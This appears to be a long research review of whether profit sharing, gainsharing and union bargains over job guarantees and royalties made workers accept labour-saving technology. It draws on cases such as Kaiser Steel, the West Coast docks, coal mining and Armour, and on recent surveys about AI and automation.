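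In French firms required to share profits, total pay rose by about 3.5 percent and basic wages did not fall on average. But all of the gain went to blue-collar workers, clerks, supervisors and technicians. Managers and engineers received a profit share but lost about as much in basic salary. Nimier-David and colleagues think this is because the minimum wage and collective agreements protected the wages of less skilled workers, while employers could trim the salaries of everyone else. If so, a legal or contractual floor under wages may matter as much as the sharing formula.

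Bonuses can also vary a good deal because the savings they are based on vary. At a metal-products plant in GAO's study, the plan showed savings of $64,500 over five months of its first year and losses of $96,000 over the other seven, because the industry was in a slump.

Some economists think pay that varies with profits can reduce layoffs. If a firm pays a worker $50,000 in fixed wages, it has a reason to lay that worker off in a recession once the job brings in less than $50,000. If it instead pays $45,000 plus a profit share that averages $5,000, it loses money on the job only when the job brings in less than about $45,000, so it should lay off fewer people. Kruse tested this and found that after adopting profit sharing, companies tended to make smaller job cuts when demand fell, particularly where the profit share had partly replaced ordinary pay. He could not rule out chance for most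 of his estimates. In theory, jobs become safer only if the profit share replaces some fixed pay, so workers have to give up part of their guaranteed income for the added security. The theory also concerns falls in demand, and a lower fixed wage of $45,000 would not protect a worker from being replaced by a machine that does the same work for $30,000.

### Grievances, absence and turnover

The firms GAO studied credited their plans with better relations between managers and workers, fewer grievances, and less absence and turnover. One manufacturer with 900 people on its plan reported all of these along with savings of 27 percent, although several of its senior managers had reservations because they lacked good ways to measure the effects. About half of the firms held an employee vote before adopting the plan, and roughly half of those held another vote later. Employees voted to continue the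 plan every time, and in all but one case approval was at least as high as before. These later results cover only plans that lasted long enough to hold a second vote.

A failed plan could leave labour relations worse than before. A company with sales of about $24 million dropped its plan after 15 months when it ran into financial trouble. Employees had not understood why they got a bonus one month and none the next, and a union official thought relations with management were twice as bad as before the plan.

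Studies that counted absences and quits, instead of relying on impressions, reached different results. Peel and Wilson (1990), in *Labour Absenteeism*, compared 49 British engineering companies and found significantly lower absence in those that shared profits or offered share options, though the difference may reflect the kind of firm that adopts such plans. *The Hidden Costs of High-Performance Work Practices* used monthly records from 25 units of one German steel plant between 1992 and 2001, and found that absence rose when the plant combined teamwork with performance pay. Workers also ran the machines for long hours when they should have been maintaining them, and quality suffered. In Kaufman's Improshare firms, the quit rate was 13.2 percent in the year before the plan and 13.1 percent in the first year with it.

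Studies disagree about how unions affect these plans, possibly because the effect depends on whether the union helps to run them. In the pooled studies by Doucouliagos and colleagues, profit sharing had a stronger link with productivity where more workers belonged to a union, and it also seemed to work better alongside employee participation in decisions. The Canadian study, however, found smaller productivity gains over five years in more unionized workplaces. For *Unionization, Union Involvement, and the Performance of Gainsharing Programs*, Kim and Voos (1997) asked managers how well their plans had done and received replies from 217 of the 622 workplaces they had identified in the United States and Canada. Unionized plants did worse than non-union ones where the union had no part in running the plan, and better where it did. Managers may have given higher ratings to plans that caused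 no fights. The finding is still plausible, because a union that helps to run a plan can check the formula for its members and has less reason to suspect a trick.

### How long plans last, and the missing failures

Of the 36 firms with plans that GAO interviewed, three had dropped them and three more thought theirs were no longer worth keeping. In Kaufman's sample, 23 percent of firms had discontinued Improshare, compared with the 15 to 20 percent that its inventor, Mitchell Fein, estimated for all users. Neither figure is a lifetime rate. None of Kaufman's plans could have been more than about ten years old, and many were only a year or two old. If the plans were four years old on average and kept ending at the same pace, about half would end within ten years of starting.

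Kim (1999), in *Determinants of the Survival of Gainsharing Programs*, surveyed 211 organizations with experience of gainsharing. Plans tended to survive where employees had approved them by vote, the union helped to administer them, the bonus group was small, and the company trained its staff, was in sound financial health and made major capital investments. Companies that can afford new equipment can probably also afford bonuses, which may explain the link between investment and survival, even though new equipment often leads to disputes over the baseline used to calculate bonuses.

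Evaluations that leave out discontinued plans can overstate the success of gainsharing. A trade article hosted by the National Metal Finishing Resource Center gives results for 110 plant managers, without making clear how they were chosen. Ninety-three reported productivity gains, and the other 17 reported poor results and had ended their plans. A survey of only the plants with active plans would have found a success rate of 100 percent. Much of the writing on gainsharing has this weakness. In *Gainsharing: A Critical Review and a Future Research Agenda*, Welbourne and Gomez-Mejia (1995) found many case studies and practitioners' reports with no theory behind them, and consultants have little reason to write up plans that collapsed.

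### Responses to labour-saving equipment

Almost none of these researchers recorded how workers felt about labour-saving machines. GAO came closest, at a manufacturer where 215 of the 225 employees were on the plan and savings averaged 14 percent over five years. The company named less resistance to labour-saving approaches as one important reason for the savings, and a few other firms mentioned less resistance to change in general. These are managers' accounts, and GAO does not describe the labour-saving approaches or say whether anyone lost a job because of them.

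A more indirect clue from the pooled studies is that profit sharing seems to work better when combined with capital investment. Workers who expect a share may put more effort into making new equipment run well, or well-managed companies may be better at both profit sharing and investment.

Output figures don't measure workers' consent to automation, because output per hour goes up whether workers welcome a machine, put up with it or lose their jobs to it.

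## Surveys of workers: does a share make people more willing to accept new technology?

The available surveys give little support to the claim, which Slichter made for Scanlon plans in 1960, that a share in the gains makes workers more willing to accept new technology. Some cover workers who have a share but ask about trust, satisfaction or new ideas instead of machines that cut jobs, while others ask about automation but very little about sharing. They fall well short of a good test, which would question the same workers before and after their employer brought in labour-saving equipment, at plants with a gainsharing plan and at similar plants without one.

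### New ideas and trust in management

The largest survey, carried out in 2006, covered a single multinational. Harden, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Who Has a Better Idea?*, analysed replies from 27,825 of its employees, 67 percent of those asked. The company's bonus depended on both its return on net assets and the results of the worker's own division, so it combined profit sharing and gainsharing. Some employees also owned shares. The survey measured how far employees thought the company encouraged, paid for and recognized new ideas, which the chapter calls a culture for innovation, and how willing and able they were to offer ideas themselves.

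Employees whose bonus was a larger part of their pay rated the culture higher, but they were no more willing to offer ideas. In two of the three versions of the analysis, people eligible for the bonus were slightly less willing than people who weren't. Employees who owned shares scored higher on both measures. Harden and colleagues suggest that the bonus rewarded current targets, such as delivering on time, while shares gain value if an idea pays off years later. One company representative told them that employees sometimes read ROI (return on investment) as "repression of innovation". The same reasoning could apply to new machines. Output often drops while people learn to run them, so workers on a monthly bonus would lose money before they gained any.

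Pay and ownership also mattered much less than how the company treated people. Together with background facts such as occupation, rank and country, they accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how employees rated the culture. Adding employees' opinions of their own team's hiring, training, goals and information raised that to about 19 percent. Where those opinions were poor, employees with more sharing rated the culture worse than those with less, perhaps because a variable bonus looked like extra risk when they lacked the means to affect it. But the pattern reversed for offering ideas, where sharing made the most difference in the worst-run teams. So the survey does not support a general rule that sharing works only alongside good training and involvement.

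Neither measure concerns machines that cut jobs. An employee may propose a better product but keep quiet about a way to do the work with fewer people.

Trust in management is arguably more relevant, because workers who accept a machine today depend on the firm to keep paying them afterwards. In *Using Profit Sharing to Enhance Employee Attitudes*, Coyle-Shapiro, Morrow and colleagues (2002) surveyed staff at a British aerospace-parts plant ten months before profit sharing began and again 20 months after. Among the 141 people who answered both times, average trust in management rose from 3.61 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale, which was still barely above the midpoint. Commitment to the company rose from 4.96 to 5.46. The only full-year payout by then had been about 4 percent of salary.

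Employees who saw the plan as the company investing in them trusted managers more in the second survey, after controlling for their trust in the first. Believing that their own work could affect profits was associated with greater commitment but not with greater trust. This suggests that workers may read a bonus as a sign of the employer's intentions, so a plan could build trust even where free riding keeps it from raising effort.

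The study has no comparison group, because almost everyone joined the plan. A management buy-out had separated the plant from its multinational owner, which could have changed how people saw their managers. Opinions of the plan and of management also came from the same questionnaire, and people who trusted managers for other reasons probably judged the plan more favorably.

The scheme needed the agreement of 80 percent of employees to launch, and the first attempt failed after managers who did not fully understand it explained it hastily. Six months later, after a clearer explanation and time to think, all but two people joined. The obstacle for at least some of the workforce had been the explanation rather than the money.

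### A firm that shared gains while it automated

Helper and Kleiner's study of an auto-parts maker is more relevant to the question, because the firm introduced gainsharing while replacing individual hand assembly with partly automated work cells. Its plants in Massachusetts, Florida, Ohio and Britain adopted the plan at different times. Sales per employee rose by about 18 percent with the plan and value added per employee by about 10 percent, though the firm was also changing its products, equipment and production methods.

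The plan did help the firm introduce new products faster. In Massachusetts and Britain, most assemblers had been on piece rates, which could add 50 to 100 percent to their base pay. They avoided new products because their pay fell while they learned the job and worked out shortcuts. A group bonus removed that penalty. But a plain hourly wage would have removed it too, and the plants that already paid by the hour had much less of this problem. The improvement therefore came largely from ending piece rates rather than from sharing gains.

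Many workers did not feel they had received a share. The new bonus ranged from nothing to 15 percent of pay. Of the surveyed workers who had been on piece rates, 45 percent thought they had taken a pay cut and 27 percent said they earned more. The fastest workers' hourly pay fell by $4 to $5 over several years. Management said about 10 percent of operators quit over the change. The 45 percent does not include them.

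The firm also had trouble when a machine saved a lot of labour. Its chief executive recalled that managers had underestimated the effect of automating the hand assembly of O-rings, which "almost killed the plan". Helper and Kleiner give this as an example of managers' fear of setting pay too high, so the problem was probably that the machine's savings went into the bonus. The same executive thought that once the bonus passed 15 percent, it was time to cut prices for customers instead of paying workers more. In practice, that limited what workers could gain from automation.

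Workers in Massachusetts showed goodwill while the bonus paid out. In 1995 many came in on their own time to sort 80,000 parts, looking for defective ones before a customer's truck arrived. But job applications at the suburban plant fell sharply after the bonus dropped from almost 7 percent of pay to nothing.

The surveys at these plants measured job satisfaction, which is a poor guide to consent. In Massachusetts, workers who thought they had few other job options were more satisfied than the rest. Such workers may put up with automation because they have nowhere else to go. The British workers were the least satisfied, and their plant, unlike the American ones, had made no commitment to avoid layoffs. But it also had low pay and poor managers. A month before the plan was due to start there, the finance director admitted to not understanding it at all. Helper and Kleiner attribute most of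 the difference between the plants to management.

### Whether the job will last

Learning a new system takes effort, and much of what people learn may be useless at another firm. *Employee resistance against innovations* (Zwick, 2002) uses this to explain why some workforces resist. Suppose that learning a system takes effort that a worker values at $3,000 and raises their pay by $2,000 a year, so they break even after 18 months. If the worker expects to lose the job within a year, or expects the firm to replace the system by then, learning it would leave them at least $1,000 worse off.

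Data from a representative sample of German service firms fit this account. Zwick found that resistance was more likely where employment was due to fall and where the firm was planning further innovations. The study did not test whether sharing the gains would have helped, but the result implies that a bonus would have to arrive quickly, since the workers with most reason to resist do not expect to be there for long. The finding about further innovations may matter more for AI than for factory machines. An employer that replaces its AI tools every year could meet resistance even if it never lays anyone off, because workers would have to keep learning new tools and would rarely have time to benefit from what they had learned.

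Job security is also one of workers' main concerns about automation in general. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. Amazon sponsored the survey, but the researchers, mostly engineers and social scientists at MIT, designed it independently. Ipsos asked whether new technology would help or harm five parts of people's working lives: safety and comfort, pay, control over their work, learning and career growth, and job security. Most answers were favourable, but in every country either pay or job security came out worst. In the United States, workers expecting a benefit to safety and comfort outnumbered those expecting harm by 30 percentage points, but for job security the share expecting harm was 5 points larger.

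Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of nine countries does not establish whether a strong welfare state makes workers less worried about automation. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which they count as having strong safety nets, workers expecting automation to help their job security outnumbered those expecting harm by between 9 and 20 points. The margin was 1 point in Australia and Britain. But it was by far the highest, at 49 points, in Poland, which they do not count as having a strong safety net. Once they allowed for differences in jobs, employers and attitudes, workers in the four countries with strong safety nets were no more positive about automation than everyone else, though workers in the United States, Britain and Australia remained slightly more negative. Nine countries are also too few to separate the effect of unemployment benefits from other differences between them.

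The survey also allows a rough comparison between bonuses and other things an employer can offer. Each figure in the table is the difference in workers' ratings of automation associated with a characteristic, after controlling for the others. Each worker's rating is an average across the five areas, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Characteristic of the worker or employer | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
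| Worker is a strong advocate of technology at work | +0.21 |
| Worker feels very valued by the employer | +0.09 |
| Employer often invests in safety and comfort | +0.08 |
| Employer often invests in skills and careers | +0.06 |
| Worker spends most of the time solving complex problems | +0.05 |
| Employer often invests in bonuses or other financial incentives | +0.02, not clearly different from zero |
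| Employer often gives workers more control over their work | −0.02, not clearly different from zero |
| Country has a strong safety net | 0.00 |

The first row is nearly circular, since people who promote technology at work are likely to like it. Among the things an employer controls, feeling valued and investment in safety are more strongly associated with workers' ratings than bonuses are, but the table may understate the effect of pay. The analysis controls for job satisfaction, which includes satisfaction with pay, so it partly attributes any good feeling from a generous bonus to job satisfaction. The differences are all small, and everything Armstrong and colleagues measured, including age and job type, explains only 17 percent of the variation in ratings.

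### Money compared with a say

An experiment in the same survey gives the best causal evidence. All participants read that their employer was about to introduce a technology to help them do their core work faster, along with four comments from imaginary colleagues, one of whom worried that it would eliminate jobs. The experiment then randomly varied what the employer offered. One group read that the employer had already settled its plan. Another read that managers would collect each employee's feedback and use it in the plan. A third read that the employer would set up a bonus system that let people earn more if they used the technology to become more efficient.

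The bonus raised the average rating of the technology from 3.20 to 3.25, a gain equal to about 7 percent of the typical spread between workers' answers. It also raised expectations about job security, although the employer had promised nothing about jobs. The estimated share of workers who thought the technology would help their job security rose from about 27 percent to just under 30. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people may take a bonus as a sign that the company is growing or in good financial health. The average rating was 0.03 points lower among workers offered input than among those with no offer.

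This offers some support for the idea that money improves attitudes, but the effect is tiny and the bonus was not gainsharing. It went to individuals who became more efficient, so a worker who expected to struggle with the technology had little to gain. A group bonus would include that worker, though people might value it less because they have little influence over it. The scenario did not say that anyone would lose a job, so the study did not measure how much a bonus would help when a layoff is certain. Participants also rated how the technology would affect them, and someone who expects to benefit can still vote against it to protect a colleague.

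The result for input is harder to interpret, because "voice" covers very different arrangements. Howard and Schneider, in *Worker Participation in Technological Change*, an essay from the early years of office computers, distinguish participation that serves the firm's goals from participation as negotiation. In the first kind, managers consult staff because staff know the work and may resist a system they did not help shape. An example is ETHICS, a method Enid Mumford developed with the Digital Equipment Corporation. A group of employees analyses its own workplace, proposes new ways to organize the work and helps choose the technology, but a management committee sets the limits. In negotiation, workers bargain over who bears the costs of the technology and who gets the benefits, and participants need not agree on its purpose.

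In the MIT scenario, the employer had already decided to introduce the technology and consulted workers only on how best to fit it in. Workers could reasonably have expected their comments to change little. The experiment therefore shows that a modest promise of money did slightly better than a chance to comment. A union that can delay a system or bargain over staffing offers workers more control, which they might value more than a bonus.

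Evidence from actual workplaces is mixed. At the auto-parts plants in Massachusetts and Florida, workers who earned more under the gainsharing plan reported a bigger improvement in satisfaction, while making suggestions had little or no link with it. At the multinational studied by Harden and colleagues, an index of personnel policies had a far stronger link with the culture for innovation than any kind of bonus did. But that index combines participation in decisions with training, careful hiring, job rotation, information sharing and job security. If job security accounts for most of the link, a company that copied the committees but kept its freedom to lay people off would gain less than it hoped.

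Armstrong and colleagues write that in their visits to workplaces they have rarely seen employers pay people for using new technology productively.

### Using AI is different from accepting automation

Workers' frequent use of AI can easily be mistaken for consent. An employee who uses a chatbot to finish a report early has not agreed to let the firm run the department with half the staff. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a paper on generative AI in European workplaces, describes evidence from several countries that employees use AI more where personnel management is better, because those employers provide the tools, train people and encourage them. It also draws on older research finding that workers with more freedom to organize their time adopt new technology more successfully. But because generative AI is cheap and easy to use, workers can also take it up without their employer's involvement.

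People may also learn a technology because they are afraid of it. In the MIT survey, which showed participants pictures of robots, 58 percent believed that one humanoid robot would displace jobs, yet 44 percent were interested in training on it. Some of them probably wanted the training to avoid being displaced, so an employer that used course sign-ups to measure enthusiasm could overestimate it.

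How an employer pays for AI use may affect how openly people use it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace, where workers competed for contract extensions. They relied less on AI advice when a personnel evaluator could see how much they used it, and their performance fell. They feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The study counted a success when a worker with AI did better than the AI alone, and making AI use visible eliminated about one in four potential successes.

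The MIT-style bonus, which rewards each person's efficiency with the new tool, could run into this problem if managers had to watch who used AI and how. A gainsharing formula uses only the group's hours and output, so nobody has to reveal how they did their part of the work. This is a practical reason to prefer a group bonus for AI, apart from any argument about fairness. The marketplace experiment did not test bonuses, but an employer with several similar offices could test them by paying individual bonuses in some and group bonuses in others.

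## Union agreements that exchanged a share of savings for mechanization

Between the 1940s and the 1970s several American unions let employers bring in labour-saving equipment in return for money, job guarantees or both. These agreements test consent better than surveys do, because workers were responding to real machines and could strike. Much of the detail comes from *Improving Productivity*, a 1971 Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin. The Bureau compiled it for a national commission seeking ways to raise productivity, so its examples are weighted towards arrangements considered worth copying.

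### Kaiser Steel

Kaiser Steel's mill at Fontana, California, came closest to trying the whole idea. By the late 1950s the company needed new equipment to compete with foreign steel, and workers feared for their jobs. They also resented the pay system. About 40 percent earned individual incentive pay, and some fairly unskilled workers on incentives took home far more than skilled colleagues on hourly rates. During the long 1959 steel strike, Kaiser broke with the other producers and signed its own contract. The raise was only a quarter of a cent an hour above the industry's last offer, according to TIME's *The Bind in Steel*. The company and the union also set up a nine-member committee, including outsiders, which spent more than two years working out a plan.

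The four-year plan began in March 1963. Kaiser promised that nobody would be out of work because of new technology. People whose jobs disappeared would move to other work or into an "employment reserve", and the workforce would shrink only as people left. According to TIME, anyone moved to a lower-paid job would keep the old rate for a year. Workers in the plan would also get 32.5 percent of any fall in the cost of producing a unit of steel, including savings on materials. This percentage was about labour's share of total costs over the previous ten years. In return, management could install machinery more freely and gradually phase out individual incentives. Workers approved the plan with 74 percent of the vote.

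TIME reported that costs in the first month were $962,000 below their 1961 level. The workers' share was about $313,000, or $79 for each of the 3,930 people in the plan. Given the job guarantee, even a much smaller bonus would have satisfied the break-even rule.

The plan's first year went well. Kaiser had lost $5.2 million in 1962 and made $11.3 million in 1963. Wildcat strikes and grievances declined, workers suggested many of the changes, and almost 30 percent of workers on individual incentives switched to the plan. The bonus became erratic after that year.

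| Period | Bonus as a share of standard hourly pay |
|---|---|
| First year of the plan | about 18% |
| 1965 | 5.3% |
| 1967 | 6.6% |
| 1968 | 15.3% |
| 1969 | 18.4% |
| 1970 | 12.3% |
| February 1971 | none |

Part of the fall came from a rule that must have looked harmless in 1963. Kaiser's workers automatically received any raise the union won at the big eastern steel companies, but Kaiser paid for it first from a reserve funded by the workers' own share of the savings. If their share came to 30 cents an hour and the eastern companies granted a 20-cent raise, Kaiser's workers would get the 20-cent raise and a 10-cent bonus. Steelworkers elsewhere would get the same 20-cent raise without having produced any savings.

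Workers who had given up individual incentives now worked beside people who had kept them and earned more. Some had also accepted a lump sum worth two years of incentive pay for switching, and had to repay it out of their bonuses. Grievances multiplied. In 1967 the committee proposed abolishing the reserve and making Kaiser pay for the industry raises directly, and workers voted by nearly two to one to continue the plan on those terms. Bonuses recovered for two years, but the share of workers in the plan fell from 73 percent in 1965 to 57 percent in 1970.

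Kaiser's workers struck for 43 days in early 1972. According to the Monthly Labor Review (1972), annual bonuses had recently averaged about $100, down from about $700 in the earlier years, and many workers wanted to go back to individual incentives. The $100 average is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 1970 figure of 12 percent, which would have been worth about $1,000 a year if standard pay was around $4 an hour. Either payments almost vanished in 1971 or the two figures measure different things. In the settlement, Kaiser stopped carrying past cost increases forward against new savings. It also guaranteed one group of workers a bonus of at least 10 percent of base pay and another group at least 15 percent, which is close to giving them an ordinary raise.

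The plan's end date is unclear, but it cannot have outlasted the mill, which closed in December 1983 according to the encyclopedia article *Kaiser Steel*. The job guarantee covered jobs lost to new technology, so it did not help workers when the whole mill closed. The company filed for bankruptcy in February 1987 and moved to end two pension plans covering 7,300 Fontana retirees. The union told the court that about 1,300 of them would immediately lose about $400 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The USW moved to block a Kaiser Steel action* (1987).

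The Bureau judged that the employment reserve and the pay protection had reduced resistance to modernization, especially among clerical and technical workers, and had cost the company very little. The bonus caused most of the trouble, and the 1972 strike was over how Kaiser calculated it, not over machines. Because Kaiser's workers had the guarantees and the bonus at the same time, their separate effects can't be known for certain, but the guarantees appear to have achieved more for their cost. TIME reported in 1963 that other steel companies feared losing control over how they spent their income and having to show union officials their private figures. Only one other steelmaker, the smaller Alan Wood, set up a similar plan.

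### Plants where the peace lasted

American Velvet, a New England textile firm with about 500 workers, had a simpler plan that lasted much longer. In 1939 it raised each weaver's load from two looms to four, and after a long strike it introduced profit sharing. About 30 percent of pre-tax profit went into a fund that the company paid out annually in proportion to earnings. Anyone who had worked at least 160 hours qualified unless they had quit or been fired for cause, so a worker laid off during the year apparently still received a share. The load rose to six looms in 1956 and eight in 1963. Each time the union's opposition was brief and mostly concerned technical improvements that would make the change easier. Between 1939 and 1968 the firm paid a bonus every year, had no strikes and sent no grievances to arbitration.

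Weavers at American Velvet had reasons besides profit sharing to accept more looms. Herbert Northup and Harvey Young, who appraised the plan in 1968, thought workers also knew that the plant, which competed with low-wage southern mills, might move if it stopped making money. The newer looms needed less attention and effort, so tending eight was not four times the work of tending two. Managers also took care to persuade the union's officers before introducing anything. The Bureau does not say whether any weavers lost their jobs as the loads rose. American Velvet is well known partly because it appeared in a 1956 report, *Causes of Industrial Peace*, whose 12 cases were chosen for being peaceful.

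The evidence from the Scanlon plants has a similar problem. Slichter and his colleagues found in 1960 that workers under these plans made many labour-saving suggestions, though the plans also had several administrative problems. The suggestions are better evidence of consent than survey answers because they are something workers did. Managers at Parker Pen, which had contracts with two unions, said in a 1970 case study that the greatest benefit of their plan was workers' willingness to accept change. But the companies with Scanlon plans were generally prosperous by the late 1960s, and a prosperous company can usually find other work for the people a machine replaces.

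Some workplaces got similar results without a bonus. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency with about 19,500 employees, ran 115 local committees of managers and union members that met monthly to review suggestions. It publicized the good suggestions but paid nothing for them. In four years the committees accepted over 2,500, 43 percent of those submitted. A University of Michigan study in 1965 found that the committees made employees more willing to accept changes in their jobs.

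### The docks

Longshoremen on the West Coast had more bargaining power than most workers because their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had strong control over hiring and the pace of work. It limited the weight of each sling load and set the size of each work gang. Rules like these preserved jobs and gave the West Coast the highest dock costs in the country. By the late 1950s the union's leaders expected mechanization to come anyway and decided to negotiate what employers would pay for the union's acceptance of it.

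In the agreement of October 1960 the union accepted labour-saving equipment and much looser work rules. The employers, through the Pacific Maritime Association, agreed to pay $27.5 million over five and a half years, about $1,900 for each registered longshoreman. Part of the money financed early retirement, paying each man up to $7,920 on top of his pension. Another part backed a wage guarantee for fully registered "A" men, which would top up their pay if mechanization, but not a slump in trade, cut their work below 35 hours a week. The employers also promised not to lay off A men because of new methods.

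The payment was a fixed sum agreed in advance, so nobody had to work out each month how much the machines had saved. The employers still thought the union ignored the new equipment's contribution to productivity, and the union suspected the employers of hiding some of the gain.

Work did not decline during the first agreement, and the wage guarantee proved unnecessary. When the parties renewed the deal in 1966, for another $34.5 million, the union asked to drop the guarantee and share out the money behind it, which came to $1,223 for each eligible member. In hindsight this was a mistake, because shippers turned to containers faster than the union had expected. Employers opened stations just off the docks where members of other unions, mainly the Teamsters, packed and unpacked the containers. Between 1960 and 1970 the hours worked by West Coast longshoremen fell from 23.5 million to 19.6 million,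 and the number of registered men fell by 15 percent.

The ILWU struck on July 1, 1971. *Waterfront History*, by the union's Seattle branch, Local 19, says members felt they were "a dying breed of workers". Their demands included control of container work and a guarantee of 40 hours' pay a week for A men and 32 for "B" men, who had a lower grade of registration. Members had cashed in an earlier guarantee five years before. The strike lasted more than four months in two stretches, separated by a court injunction. According to Bornstein (1972), in *Developments in Industrial Relations*, the settlement guaranteed full-time men 36 hours a week and part-time men 18. Employers financed the guarantee with a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that anyone outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

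A federal Pay Board, which was then limiting raises to fight inflation, cut the longshoremen's first-year gain in pay and benefits from 20.9 to 14.9 percent. That was still far above its usual guideline, and the Board gave the productivity gains of the past ten years as one reason for the exception. Even so, the bargain between union and employers depended on the Board, which acted on behalf of consumers and had no part in the 1960 agreement.

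New York's dock employers made a similar exchange in 1965 with the International Longshoremen's Association, which agreed to cut the minimum gang from 20 men to 17 in two steps. In return, the employers guaranteed 1,600 hours of pay a year, rising in 1969 to 2,080, a full year's work. The original guarantee covered only men who had worked at least 700 hours in the previous contract year. Wildcat strikes accompanied some of the staffing changes, and in 1968 the union struck again, mainly over containers.

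Employers on the East and Gulf coasts also came to pay royalties on containers, which fund yearly payments to longshoremen. The union still opposes automation after decades of these payments. In October 2024, about 45,000 longshoremen struck for three days and went back when employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides put off the question of automation, and the union wanted jobs in return for accepting new machines. The contract they agreed on in January 2025 rules out fully automated equipment and ties new semi-automated equipment to extra jobs.

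### Coal and cars

The coal miners' union accepted mechanization in return for a payment, without a job guarantee. In 1950 John L. Lewis, head of the United Mine Workers, signed a contract with the large soft-coal companies that required them to pay a royalty on every ton into a fund for miners' pensions and medical care. The royalty began at 30 cents and rose to 40 cents in 1952. Because the royalty depended on tonnage, not the number of miners, machines could replace union members without reducing the fund's income. Soft-coal mining employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and fewer than 170,000 in 1960.

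The bargain succeeded by one measure, because the industry had repeated national strikes in the 1940s but was largely peaceful for the rest of the 1950s. In 1960, however, the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, so those who had given up most for mechanization lost their share of the savings. Lewis's agreement had kept the support of miners with jobs, but a backlash came in 1962 and 1963, when unemployed miners in eastern Kentucky travelled from mine to mine as pickets.

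General Motors' contracts with the United Automobile Workers compensated workers for technical progress through wages. The 1948 contract raised pay with the cost of living and added a further 3 cents an hour each year to reflect the economy's long-run growth in productivity. The 1950 contract ran for five years, increased the annual raise to 4 cents and added pensions. A fixed yearly raise gives workers no incentive to work harder, because it doesn't depend on the plant's performance. But anyone can check it against a pay slip, and new machines cannot cause disputes over the baseline for measuring savings.

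The car contracts did not guarantee lifetime jobs, but in time they gave workers a claim on jobs elsewhere in the company. When Ford closed its Dallas assembly plant in February 1971, all 1,600 to 1,700 workers could transfer. Nearly 800 moved to Kansas City, Chicago or Louisville, but by April only 400 to 500 of them remained there. Many of those who left had returned to Dallas and taken severance pay.

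Steady raises also did not settle the pace of work. In early 1972 workers at General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio, struck over work standards that a new management division had imposed. The Reuther Library, a labour archive, quotes a description of them as probably better educated than any earlier generation of industrial workers and as having learned to question traditional values. Most were too young to have had any part in making the 1950 bargain they had inherited.

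### Payments to people who had already lost their jobs

Armour, a meatpacking company, closed nine plants in the late 1950s and planned to close six more, as production moved from big cities to small automated plants in the countryside. In 1959 the company and its two unions created a $500,000 automation fund, under a committee with a neutral chairman, to retrain displaced workers and move them to other plants. The fund was small compared with the company's severance pay, which averaged about $2,000 for those who took it. The whole fund would have come to about $310 for each of the 1,600 people Armour displaced at Omaha in 1968.

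Few of these workers had skills that other industries wanted, and many were middle-aged or older. When the Fort Worth plant closed in 1962, only three of the 800 eligible workers transferred permanently. Some did not want to give up severance pay, which averaged $2,840, and others did not want to leave home. Black workers and other minorities, who made up three-quarters of the workforce at Kansas City, faced a move to all-white rural towns. The committee then let people try the new plant for a few months and still take the severance pay if they went back. After that, 183 of about 1,040 eligible workers moved permanently from Sioux City, and 215 of 1,230 from Omaha.

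The other measures helped some people a good deal. From 1961 Armour had to give 90 days' notice of a closure, and from 1967 six months' notice, which left time to organize training and contact employers. At Omaha, workers aged 55 to 62 with 20 years' service could take a monthly pension of at least $150, one and a half times the normal amount. About 500 of the 1,600 workers there accepted a transfer or a pension, and another 500 found local work without claiming unemployment benefit. The remaining 600 or so did neither. Across all the closures, many people found no new job or took one that paid less than meatpacking.

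If a packinghouse worker earned about $3 an hour, $2,000 was roughly four months' pay. Davis and von Wachter's estimates, which cover men who lost jobs in later decades, put the lasting loss at 1.4 years' pay or more. Payments on Armour's scale were welcome but could not have fully compensated most workers. The union supported the committee and endorsed the severance pay, but it still wanted the closures to end. It pressed the government to change tax rules that it thought encouraged companies to replace old plants with automated ones.

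Records and jukeboxes were taking work from live musicians, so from 1942 their union barred members from making recordings until the record companies paid. After a second stoppage in 1948, the companies agreed to pay a royalty on sales into an independent trust, which hired musicians to give free concerts. Between 1950 and 1970 the trust spent almost $100 million, and in its later years it employed over 300,000 musicians a year, whether or not they belonged to the union.

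The musicians who made the records objected to the arrangement because their playing earned the royalties, but none of the money went to them specifically. Some on the West Coast left the union over this, and a new settlement in 1964 redirected half of the concert money to recording musicians. When payments go mainly to displaced workers, the workers who still generate the money may come to think it is theirs.

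### Who was protected, and for how long

Job protection for existing workers seems to have mattered more than the size of any payment. The Pacific employers offered it in 1960 and Kaiser in 1963, and both got several years of cooperation. Railway unions wanted it enough to turn down generous payments. When Amtrak took over passenger trains in 1971 and planned to cut 114 of the 300, the law required the railroads to protect staff who lost work. The Secretary of Labor approved full wages and benefits for up to six years, minus whatever a worker earned elsewhere. An association of rail union presidents called the plan "completely deficient" because the association wanted jobs to disappear only as people died, retired or quit, though the unions may have been bargaining for more.

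Cutting jobs only through attrition, by not replacing people who leave, limits how fast an employer can automate. If 5 percent of staff leave each year and none are replaced, cutting the workforce by a fifth takes more than four years and halving it takes over 13. A 1965 agreement between five rail unions and several railways allowed cuts of up to 6 percent of jobs a year, by attrition only, except when business fell sharply. A company that hoped to halve a department with AI in two years could not make Kaiser's promise unless it had other work for people or paid many of them to leave.

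Attrition also becomes harder to afford as a company's finances get worse. In March 1972, the bankrupt Penn Central railroad announced that it would begin phasing out 6,000 of its 18,000 conductors and brakemen. It expected smaller crews to save $98 million a year after severance payments. The Monthly Labor Review reports that the union's president threatened to retaliate, and President Nixon issued an order that barred a strike for 60 days.

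Where money helped keep labor peace, it was usually steady and easy to understand. General Motors' yearly raise and American Velvet's annual bonus lasted. But Kaiser's bonus rose and fell with material costs, vacation costs and other companies' wage settlements, and when it fell, workers saw it as a pay cut. Workers or their union officers also usually had a say in the change. Kaiser's workers voted on the plan and its revision, and the dock agreement's grievance system kept the two sides talking throughout the 1960s. The votes and the grievance system each helped postpone a strike but did not ultimately prevent one.

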